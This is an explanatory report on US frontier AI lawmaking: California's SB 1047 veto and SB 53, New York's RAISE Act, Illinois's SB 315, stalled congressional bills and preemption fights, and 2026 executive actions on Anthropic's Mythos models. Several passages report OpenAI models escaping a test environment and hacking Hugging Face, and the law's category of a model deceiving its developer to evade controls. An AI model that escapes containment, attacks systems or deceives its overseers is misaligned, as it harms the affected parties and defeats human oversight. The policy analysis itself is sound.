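The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, but three states have passed laws on frontier models. California's governor signed the first, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, 1,034 days after ChatGPT's release. He had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. New York followed with the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, and Illinois with SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

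### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, 434 days after ChatGPT's release. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order, at a cost of over $100 million. According to a later summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), before training a model, a developer needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable catastrophic harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill also required independent audits and created a state Board of Frontier Models that could update which models the law covered.

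The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Wiener substantially changed it on 15 August in response to industry advice, including by dropping a penalty for perjury. The Assembly passed the new version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then approved it by 30 to 9.

The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also endorsed it. Opponents included smaller technology companies, academics who favored open-source AI, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which said that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024). Pho (2026) recalls in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress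 also intervened against it, an unusual step for a state bill. Leicht observed that the concessions won over few critics.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, 235 days after its introduction. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how models were used and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that a state should not regulate such risks.

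### How the expert report became SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading experts would help the state develop rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. Their final report came out on 17 June 2025, 261 days after the veto. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders check those disclosures.

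Senator Scott Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. On 9 July, 22 days after the report, he expanded it to require transparency from the largest AI companies, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The expanded bill took from the report public disclosure of safety practices, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting serious incidents, which developers must use and members of the public may use.

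| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety framework | Protocol and shutdown capability before training; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Company publishes and follows its own framework, and summarizes its risk assessments at release |
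| Outside checks | Independent audits | Company describes how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Liability | For harm a model causes, or an imminent threat to public safety | For missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents or breaking the company's own framework |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |

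For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million under SB 1047, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

SB 53 lets each company decide which abilities would make a model too dangerous and what to do about them, without setting a required level of safety, but the company must then follow through on what it commits to. It must consider the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion in property. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also counts fine-tuning toward the 10^26 threshold,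 which Biden's order had neither required nor ruled out.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of the risks from models they use internally. The summaries are confidential, but they let officials learn about a model that has no release date.

SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, even though Newsom's veto message had objected to regulating only the largest models. It also added a revenue test, despite the working group's caution against generic thresholds based on a company's size. The group had cited DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model, and business groups quoted its warning to the legislature. However, a size threshold is easy to check and spares small firms the paperwork. Newsom signed the bill, which suggests that he minded the threshold less than the burdens SB 1047 attached to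 it.

### Eight days of amendments

Amendments to SB 53 dated 5 September 2025 removed independent audits, which were to start in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused harm. The Assembly committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on the bill. The Senate gave final approval on 13 September, by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53*, 2025).

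*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticizes the late changes to the whistleblower rules. The new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, which excludes engineers elsewhere in the company and outside contractors who test models. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report that a company has broken the law, but reporting a danger is riskier for them when no law has been broken.

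Another amendment made the law harder to update. An earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Under the final text, the Department of Technology recommends changes once a year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law.

### New York's RAISE Act

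New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, before California had acted. The act's original version was closer to SB 1047. It required companies that spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and adopt "appropriate" safeguards against disasters that could kill over 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. The original version also barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

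Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act unless legislators replaced its entire text with California's. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, negotiated a compromise. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), much of the text would follow SB 53, but companies would have to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The final act sets lower fines than the original and does not require audits or whistleblower protection.

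New York's procedure allowed Hochul to sign the original bill in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it afterwards. She signed the amendments 98 days later, on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department can therefore add detail without returning to the legislature, which may eventually matter more than the provisions the state gave up.

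### Illinois adds audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, 47 days after its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, spoke for it on the Senate floor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws. The act adds stronger internal channels for whistleblowers and bars cities and counties from regulating AI.

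Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which no other US jurisdiction requires. According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), the auditors check whether a company follows its own framework. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass, but a company that promised careful testing would find it harder to hide that it had skipped the tests to meet a launch date. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. If so, a rule in one state may change practice across the country.

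### What sped up the later laws

| Bill | Interval | Days |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Introduction, 7 February 2024, to veto, 29 September 2024 | 235 |
| SB 53 | Introduction, 7 January 2025, to signature, 29 September 2025 | 265 |
| SB 53 | Signature to effect, 1 January 2026 | 94 |
| RAISE Act | Passage, June 2025, to signature, 19 December 2025 | 172 to 201 |
| RAISE Act | Signature to effect, 1 January 2027 | 378 |
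| SB 315 | Senate floor, 20 May 2026, to signature, 6 July 2026 | 47 |

SB 53 took 30 days longer to go from introduction to signature than SB 1047 took to go from introduction to veto, but its expanded text was signed just 82 days after Wiener announced it in July. The experts had already worked on the hard questions the previous winter and spring, and Wiener could reuse parts of SB 1047, including the computing threshold and a plan for a public computing cluster.

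New York and Illinois then reused text from California's law. Hochul signed New York's law 81 days after Newsom signed California's, and Pritzker signed Illinois's 280 days after Newsom. Legislators who adopt another state's definitions don't have to argue again about what a frontier model is, and companies can comply with several laws using largely the same documents. Even with borrowed text, the wait between signing and taking effect is four times as long in New York as in California.

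A narrower scope also brought company support. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, writing that it would formalize what Anthropic and many of its competitors already did and keep any of them from cutting back on safety to gain an advantage. In Illinois, Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the technology lobby in fighting the bill. Another motive was uniformity, since most companies would rather follow one moderate rule than 50 different ones. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to build a "de facto" national standard from matching state laws.

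Both Hochul and Pritzker blamed federal inaction. When he signed the Illinois law, Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The lack of a federal law explains why states acted, but not why they succeeded in 2025 and 2026, since there was no federal law in 2024 either. The threat of federal preemption may have encouraged states to adopt similar texts. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws. One of his reasons was that 50 states might write 50 conflicting laws.

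### SB 53's first year

Most evidence about how SB 53 is working is still confidential. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary of them no earlier than January 2027, without naming companies. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and must do so in court.

The best-known test of the reporting rule came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to Pho, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the law's definition, a break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage is reportable only if the model deceived its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

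In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had originally opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). It wanted the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill.

### A modest law or a vetoed one

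Critics say the states passed their laws quickly by giving up the strongest provisions. SB 53 does not ban dangerous releases, require audits or create liability for harm a model causes. The Hugging Face case showed that these concessions had consequences, because a law meant to give officials early warning did not require a report on one of the most serious AI incidents to date.

Supporters reply that a vetoed bill imposes no requirements. During the debate over the RAISE Act, the Institute for Law & AI argued that if modest laws fail, the likely result is a worse law or none. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares all three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later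 policy, but warns that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The report is not neutral, because one of its writers, Cuéllar, helped lead the governor's working group.

Stronger provisions do not appear to have slowed California's legislature, which passed SB 1047 in about 200 days and the weaker SB 53 in 249. The weaker text won the governor's signature, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In that year OpenAI released three flagship models, xAI's Grok-3 passed the 10^26 threshold, and Trump revoked the federal reporting duty in Biden's order. For the 346 days between that repeal and SB 53's effective date, neither Biden's order nor a California law required frontier developers to report on the dangers of their models.

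SB 53 has therefore done more than SB 1047 ever did, and it gave New York and Illinois a text to build on. But California may have given up more than it had to. Illinois restored the audits within ten months and kept the support of both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that California could have kept the audits. By then, though, companies had spent six months complying with SB 53, and auditing a framework they had already published was a smaller additional requirement.

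## The United States Congress: hearings and bills without a frontier AI law

The governors of New York and Illinois both blamed Congress for leaving frontier AI to the states. Congress had been discussing the subject since 16 May 2023, when a Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. By 4 December 2026, 1,465 days after ChatGPT's release, it had not enacted a frontier AI law.

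### The hearing of May 2023

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing 167 days after ChatGPT's release and 63 days after GPT-4's (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023). *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2023) lists three witnesses: Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. The session opened with a recorded warning about what happens "when technology outpaces regulation", in the voice of the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal. ChatGPT wrote the words, and voice-cloning software produced the recording.

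Altman proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away, as Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported. Marcus also wanted a dedicated regulator. Montgomery disagreed with them and asked for "precision regulation", according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*. IBM used the term to mean rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. France, Germany and Italy made much the same argument in Brussels six months later.

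Senators of both parties liked the idea of an agency, including the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In September 2023, 115 days after the hearing, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published an outline for a law that included licensing, but the outline went no further.

The hearing was not an especially fast response. Italy had blocked ChatGPT, negotiated changes and let it return 18 days before Altman testified.

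### Forums, a roadmap and a task force

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer thought senators needed to learn about AI before they legislated. Between 13 September and 6 December 2023, he and three colleagues held nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, with executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. At the first, Schumer asked whether government should regulate AI, and everyone present raised a hand, but such general agreement did not help much with drafting a bill.

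The four senators published their roadmap on 15 May 2024, 532 days after ChatGPT's release and a day short of a year after the hearing. It recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research. It left committees to work out when the law should require testing of frontier models before release.

The House of Representatives started later. In February 2024, its leaders set up a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, chaired by Republican Jay Obernolte. The task force reported on 17 December 2024, 301 days after it was set up and 748 days after ChatGPT's release. It made 89 recommendations and favored letting existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields. That Congress had about two weeks left, and its unfinished bills would lapse when it ended.

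Neither document proposed a licensing agency. Some of the time was well spent, since Obernolte and several other members learned enough to write detailed bills in 2026. But in those 19 months Congress only recognized the problem and began to decide on a response, and it imposed no new duties on developers.

### Where the bills stopped

Members of Congress proposed 181 AI-related bills in 2023 alone, by Stanford University's count. Most AI provisions that Congress enacted were parts of larger laws, such as the annual defense authorization, and none regulated the safety of frontier models. "Dozens" more bills to regulate the industry or help it grow had appeared by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills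 Cleared Committee this Summer*).

A bill normally has to pass through the committee responsible for its subject. For AI in the Senate, that is the Commerce Committee, not the Judiciary subcommittee that questioned Altman. The proposals also relied on different agencies, which gives a different set of committees a claim on each bill. A bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models. One from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Obernolte's would use the Commerce Department.

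Committee chairs also decide when their committees take up bills. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, canceled a markup (a session to amend and vote on a bill) before the August 2026 recess because he wanted to focus on child safety.

Once a bill reaches the Senate floor, it usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and force a vote. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025 and 2026, so they needed support from at least seven other senators to pass a frontier AI bill. One large exception is reconciliation, a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority. Republican leaders tried to use it to stop states from regulating AI.

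### Preemption

Companies and many Republicans wanted a federal law mainly because it could override state laws (preemption). Most Democrats and a good number of Republicans did not want to override state laws unless Congress replaced them with something at least as strong.

Congress's first major attempt to block state AI laws offered nothing in their place. On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget reconciliation bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate's Byrd rule limits such bills to provisions with a real effect on the budget, which a ban on state laws does not obviously have. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes. A late compromise to shorten it to five years collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove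 the moratorium from the bill.

That count overstates how united senators were. Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once its defeat was certain. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

House leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill and failed. On 11 December 2025, 163 days after the Senate vote, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and directed officials to withhold some broadband funds from states with burdensome ones. The order also called for federal legislation to override state AI laws, since a president cannot repeal them.

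In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax, and in exchange would override state laws on AI development for three years. It also included older bipartisan bills, among them one that would give CAISI, the federal testing center, a statutory basis. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but "net-negative" as written because it would override so much state law.

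Obernolte and Trahan responded with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It kept the safety frameworks and added independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress. One sponsor mentioned that an AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week, but the incident didn't prompt the bill, which had been drafted in June.

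The FRONTIER Act would override new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures but generally let states regulate how people use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that state laws would lose force immediately, while the private auditors meant to replace state oversight would take years to establish themselves. The group also said that the override had no end date, but Roll Call described a three-year limit.

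The timing objection is a good one and holds even for someone who prefers a single national standard. Delaying preemption until the audits were working could address it. But redrafting could not resolve the conflict over preemption itself, which was the main thing the bill offered companies and the main reason safety groups opposed it.

### Companies, China and the president

The industry's position on regulation changed considerably after 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing. In March 2025, the company asked the White House for relief from state AI rules. That May, 723 days after proposing a licensing agency, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then put more than $100 million behind a campaign group that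 opposed candidates who favored strict state rules.

In September 2026 the companies changed direction again. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their own products might threaten human survival. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry must slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said he had never seen an industry ask for regulation. But Altman had asked for it in 2023. His reversal between then and September 2026 is a reason to judge companies by the bills they support rather than by their general statements.

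Congress still did not act, so company lobbying cannot be the whole explanation. The leaders disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve:

| Leader | Position in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|
| President Trump | Called the danger a "hoax"; said existing powers and a strong president were enough |
| Mike Johnson, Republican speaker of the House | Companies can regulate themselves; a moratorium would give up the lead over China |
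| John Thune, Republican leader of the Senate | Favored guardrails for frontier models, with a "light touch" |
| Hakeem Jeffries, Democratic leader in the House | Wanted to slow the pace of development |
| Maria Cantwell, senior Democrat on Senate Commerce | Wanted strong standards and independent testing; opposed overriding states with a weak federal rule |

Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* that Thune also spoke of a race with China. The fear of losing that race is a serious argument against stopping AI development, which Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence might do. It is a much weaker argument against the FRONTIER Act, because a company with $500 million in revenue would lose very little time by publishing a safety framework and hiring an auditor.

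Trump's opposition was also a practical obstacle, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers and few Republicans wanted to spend scarce floor time on a bill their own president had mocked. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Johnson let the House leave for a six-week recess that ran past the election. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to try to pass a short bill requiring companies to build in a "kill switch". *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that he called anything broader "impossible" before the election.

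The most promising talks were in the Senate, between Thune, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their unpublished draft would have required developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block an unsafe release, subject to appeal in federal court. The negotiators had not settled who would run the tests or how much power the government would have. On 16 September, a coalition led by groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and no override of stronger state laws. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had not yet agreed on the bill.

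Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." September 2026 was arguably such a moment, and members of Congress responded with letters, a new caucus and several speeches.

### The Take It Down Act

Cruz and Klobuchar had already passed one AI law together. In October 2023, classmates used AI tools to make fake nude pictures of teenage girls in Texas and New Jersey, and the girls and their parents took the matter to Congress. The two senators introduced the Take It Down Act on 18 June 2024. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote, but the bill lapsed. The Senate passed it again in February 2025, also without a recorded vote, and the House approved it 409 to 2 in April. Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

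| Counted from | Days to signature | Days to the platforms' removal duty |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, 30 November 2022 | 901 | 1,266 |
| The school incidents, October 2023 | 566 to 596 | 931 to 961 |
| The bill's introduction, 18 June 2024 | 335 | 700 |

The incidents are the fairest starting point for measuring the lag, since ChatGPT did not make the images. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalize those that do not.

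The bill faced almost none of the obstacles to a frontier law. No senator objected, so its supporters did not need to find 60 votes. The president, his wife, Meta and other large platforms all supported it. The bill added a criminal offense and gave an existing agency one more rule to enforce, so members did not have to decide what a frontier model was or who should test it. Victims could also describe what had happened to them, whereas the worst harms that a frontier law is meant to prevent have not happened yet.

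Electricity costs, which voters could see on their monthly bills, are a similar case. On 16 September 2026, the House passed legislation on what data centers pay for power while frontier AI bills were still pending.

Even so, 335 days is slow for a bill that almost everyone supported. The same two senators could not pass a bill on frontier models, a harder subject that drew real opposition.

### Three proposals after the midterms

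Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Members have already published plans for legislation. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and later a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act.

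*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
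| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, checked before internal or public use |

The SAFE AI Act, the most far-reaching of the bills, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it forbid AI systems from developing their successors unaided. The MONITOR Act revives the licensing proposal that Altman made to senators 1,297 days earlier.

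None of the three would override stronger state laws. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor and not a ceiling, and Maloy, a Utah Republican, welcomed the room it leaves for her state. Leaving stronger state laws in place removes the objection that most divided supporters of regulation, but it may also have lost Republican votes. Obernolte is not a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking.

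Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could begin issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. At the recent median of 75 days between flagship models, OpenAI would release about seven more in those 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. Congress could start the simpler duties, such as incident reporting, much sooner, though a new regulator needs time to hire people who can test a model, as Britain's taskforce found.

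As of 4 December 2026, none of the three was law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must start again. In the next Congress, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide what reaches the floor. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

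## Claude Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: American action within days and weeks

In June 2026, the US government acted on AI faster than it ever had, but under rules that the public, and often the companies, could not read. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, 56 days after the announcement that led to it. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used existing powers to place export controls on two Anthropic models that were three days old, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide. Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In September, Trump said that existing powers were enough to deal with dangerous AI.

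| Model | Government action | Date in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, announced 7 April | Briefing for bank chiefs | 7 April | 0 |
| | Executive Order 14409 signed | 2 June | 56 |
| | Review framework finished | 1 August | 116 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released 9 June | Export controls imposed | 12 June | 3 |
| | Controls on Mythos 5 partly lifted | 26 June | 17 |
| | All controls lifted | 30 June | 21 |
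| GPT-5.6, previewed 26 June | Request to limit the release | By 25 June | Before release |
| | Officials drop their objection to a wide release | 7 July | 11 |

### Mythos Preview and the bank chiefs

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the general public. Its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* attributes this decision to a large increase in the model's capabilities. The main worry was hacking. In internal tests the model had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that people had overlooked for 27 years, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog. Anthropic gave the model to companies that could use it to repair such flaws. The partners in this program, *Project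 Glasswing* (2026), included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks at the Treasury and warned them about the model. Five chief executives attended, including those of Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, according to Notice & Comment.

The lag of zero days makes the government's response look faster than it was. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Anthropic had also discussed the model's hacking abilities with officials before announcing it, so the government had begun to recognize the problem by then. Canada's central bank, which had no reported head start, met the country's major banks three days later.

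The meeting imposed no obligations and produced no written record or public statement. Notice & Comment argues that if hackers later broke into one of the banks, shareholders could accuse its directors of ignoring a warning from the country's two most senior financial officials, and no document would show what the warning had been. The article recommends a confidential written summary after every such meeting. A summary sent a few days later would not have delayed the warning, though officials may prefer to leave no record because courts can demand documents and later officials may feel bound by them.

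Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic described the decision as its own, and nobody has pointed to a law that required the company to wait. Willison quotes Anthropic's plan to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous output. It did so with Fable 5 after 63 days, so the government had only that long to prepare.

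### The order that Trump called off, then signed

Officials used most of those 63 days to write an executive order. Mythos led them to consider one, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic says it worked with the government on the approach for about ten weeks up to 30 June, which puts the start around 21 April, two weeks after the announcement.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He said publicly that parts of it might get in the way of the country's lead over China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Several technology leaders had also lobbied against the order in private. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, telephoned him that day, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that build frontier models, made similar calls. OpenAI supported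 the order, according to Semafor. One source told Axios that the main reason for the cancellation was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

He signed Executive Order 14409 in private 12 days later, on 2 June. The text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it, while the signed order allowed 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the drafters of the review had to consult (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

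The shorter, 30-day window was a real concession to the companies. OpenAI's recent flagship models have come out a median of 75 days apart, so under a 90-day review the next model would often have been ready before officials finished reviewing the last one. Even a 30-day review takes up 40% of the median gap between models.

The administration had also considered making the reviews mandatory but dropped the idea. Republican Senator Josh Hawley welcomed the order but said he would make the reviews mandatory. Two advocacy groups that also welcomed the order asked Congress to require them.

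### What the order created

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a review procedure and a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications, consults other officials and then decides which models qualify.

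A developer that chooses to take part can then do three things:

1. ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their own defenses.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait considerably longer.

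Because the criteria are classified, developers cannot tell in advance whether they are covered, whereas President Biden's order used a published computing threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the public also cannot comment on the criteria, as it could with an ordinary federal standard. Foreign developers may hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American spy agency. The firm also expects the voluntary review to become mandatory in practice once most large companies take part.

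The security agencies that assess these models, including the NSA, also want to use them. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The order provided no new money, and the details that companies hand over will make the government's computers a more attractive target.

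Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. The administration has relied on this disclaimer ever since. But the disclaimer covers only the review, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department could still restrict a model under another law, as it did ten days later.

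### Three days from release to export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of approved partners and Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards, to the public. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total.

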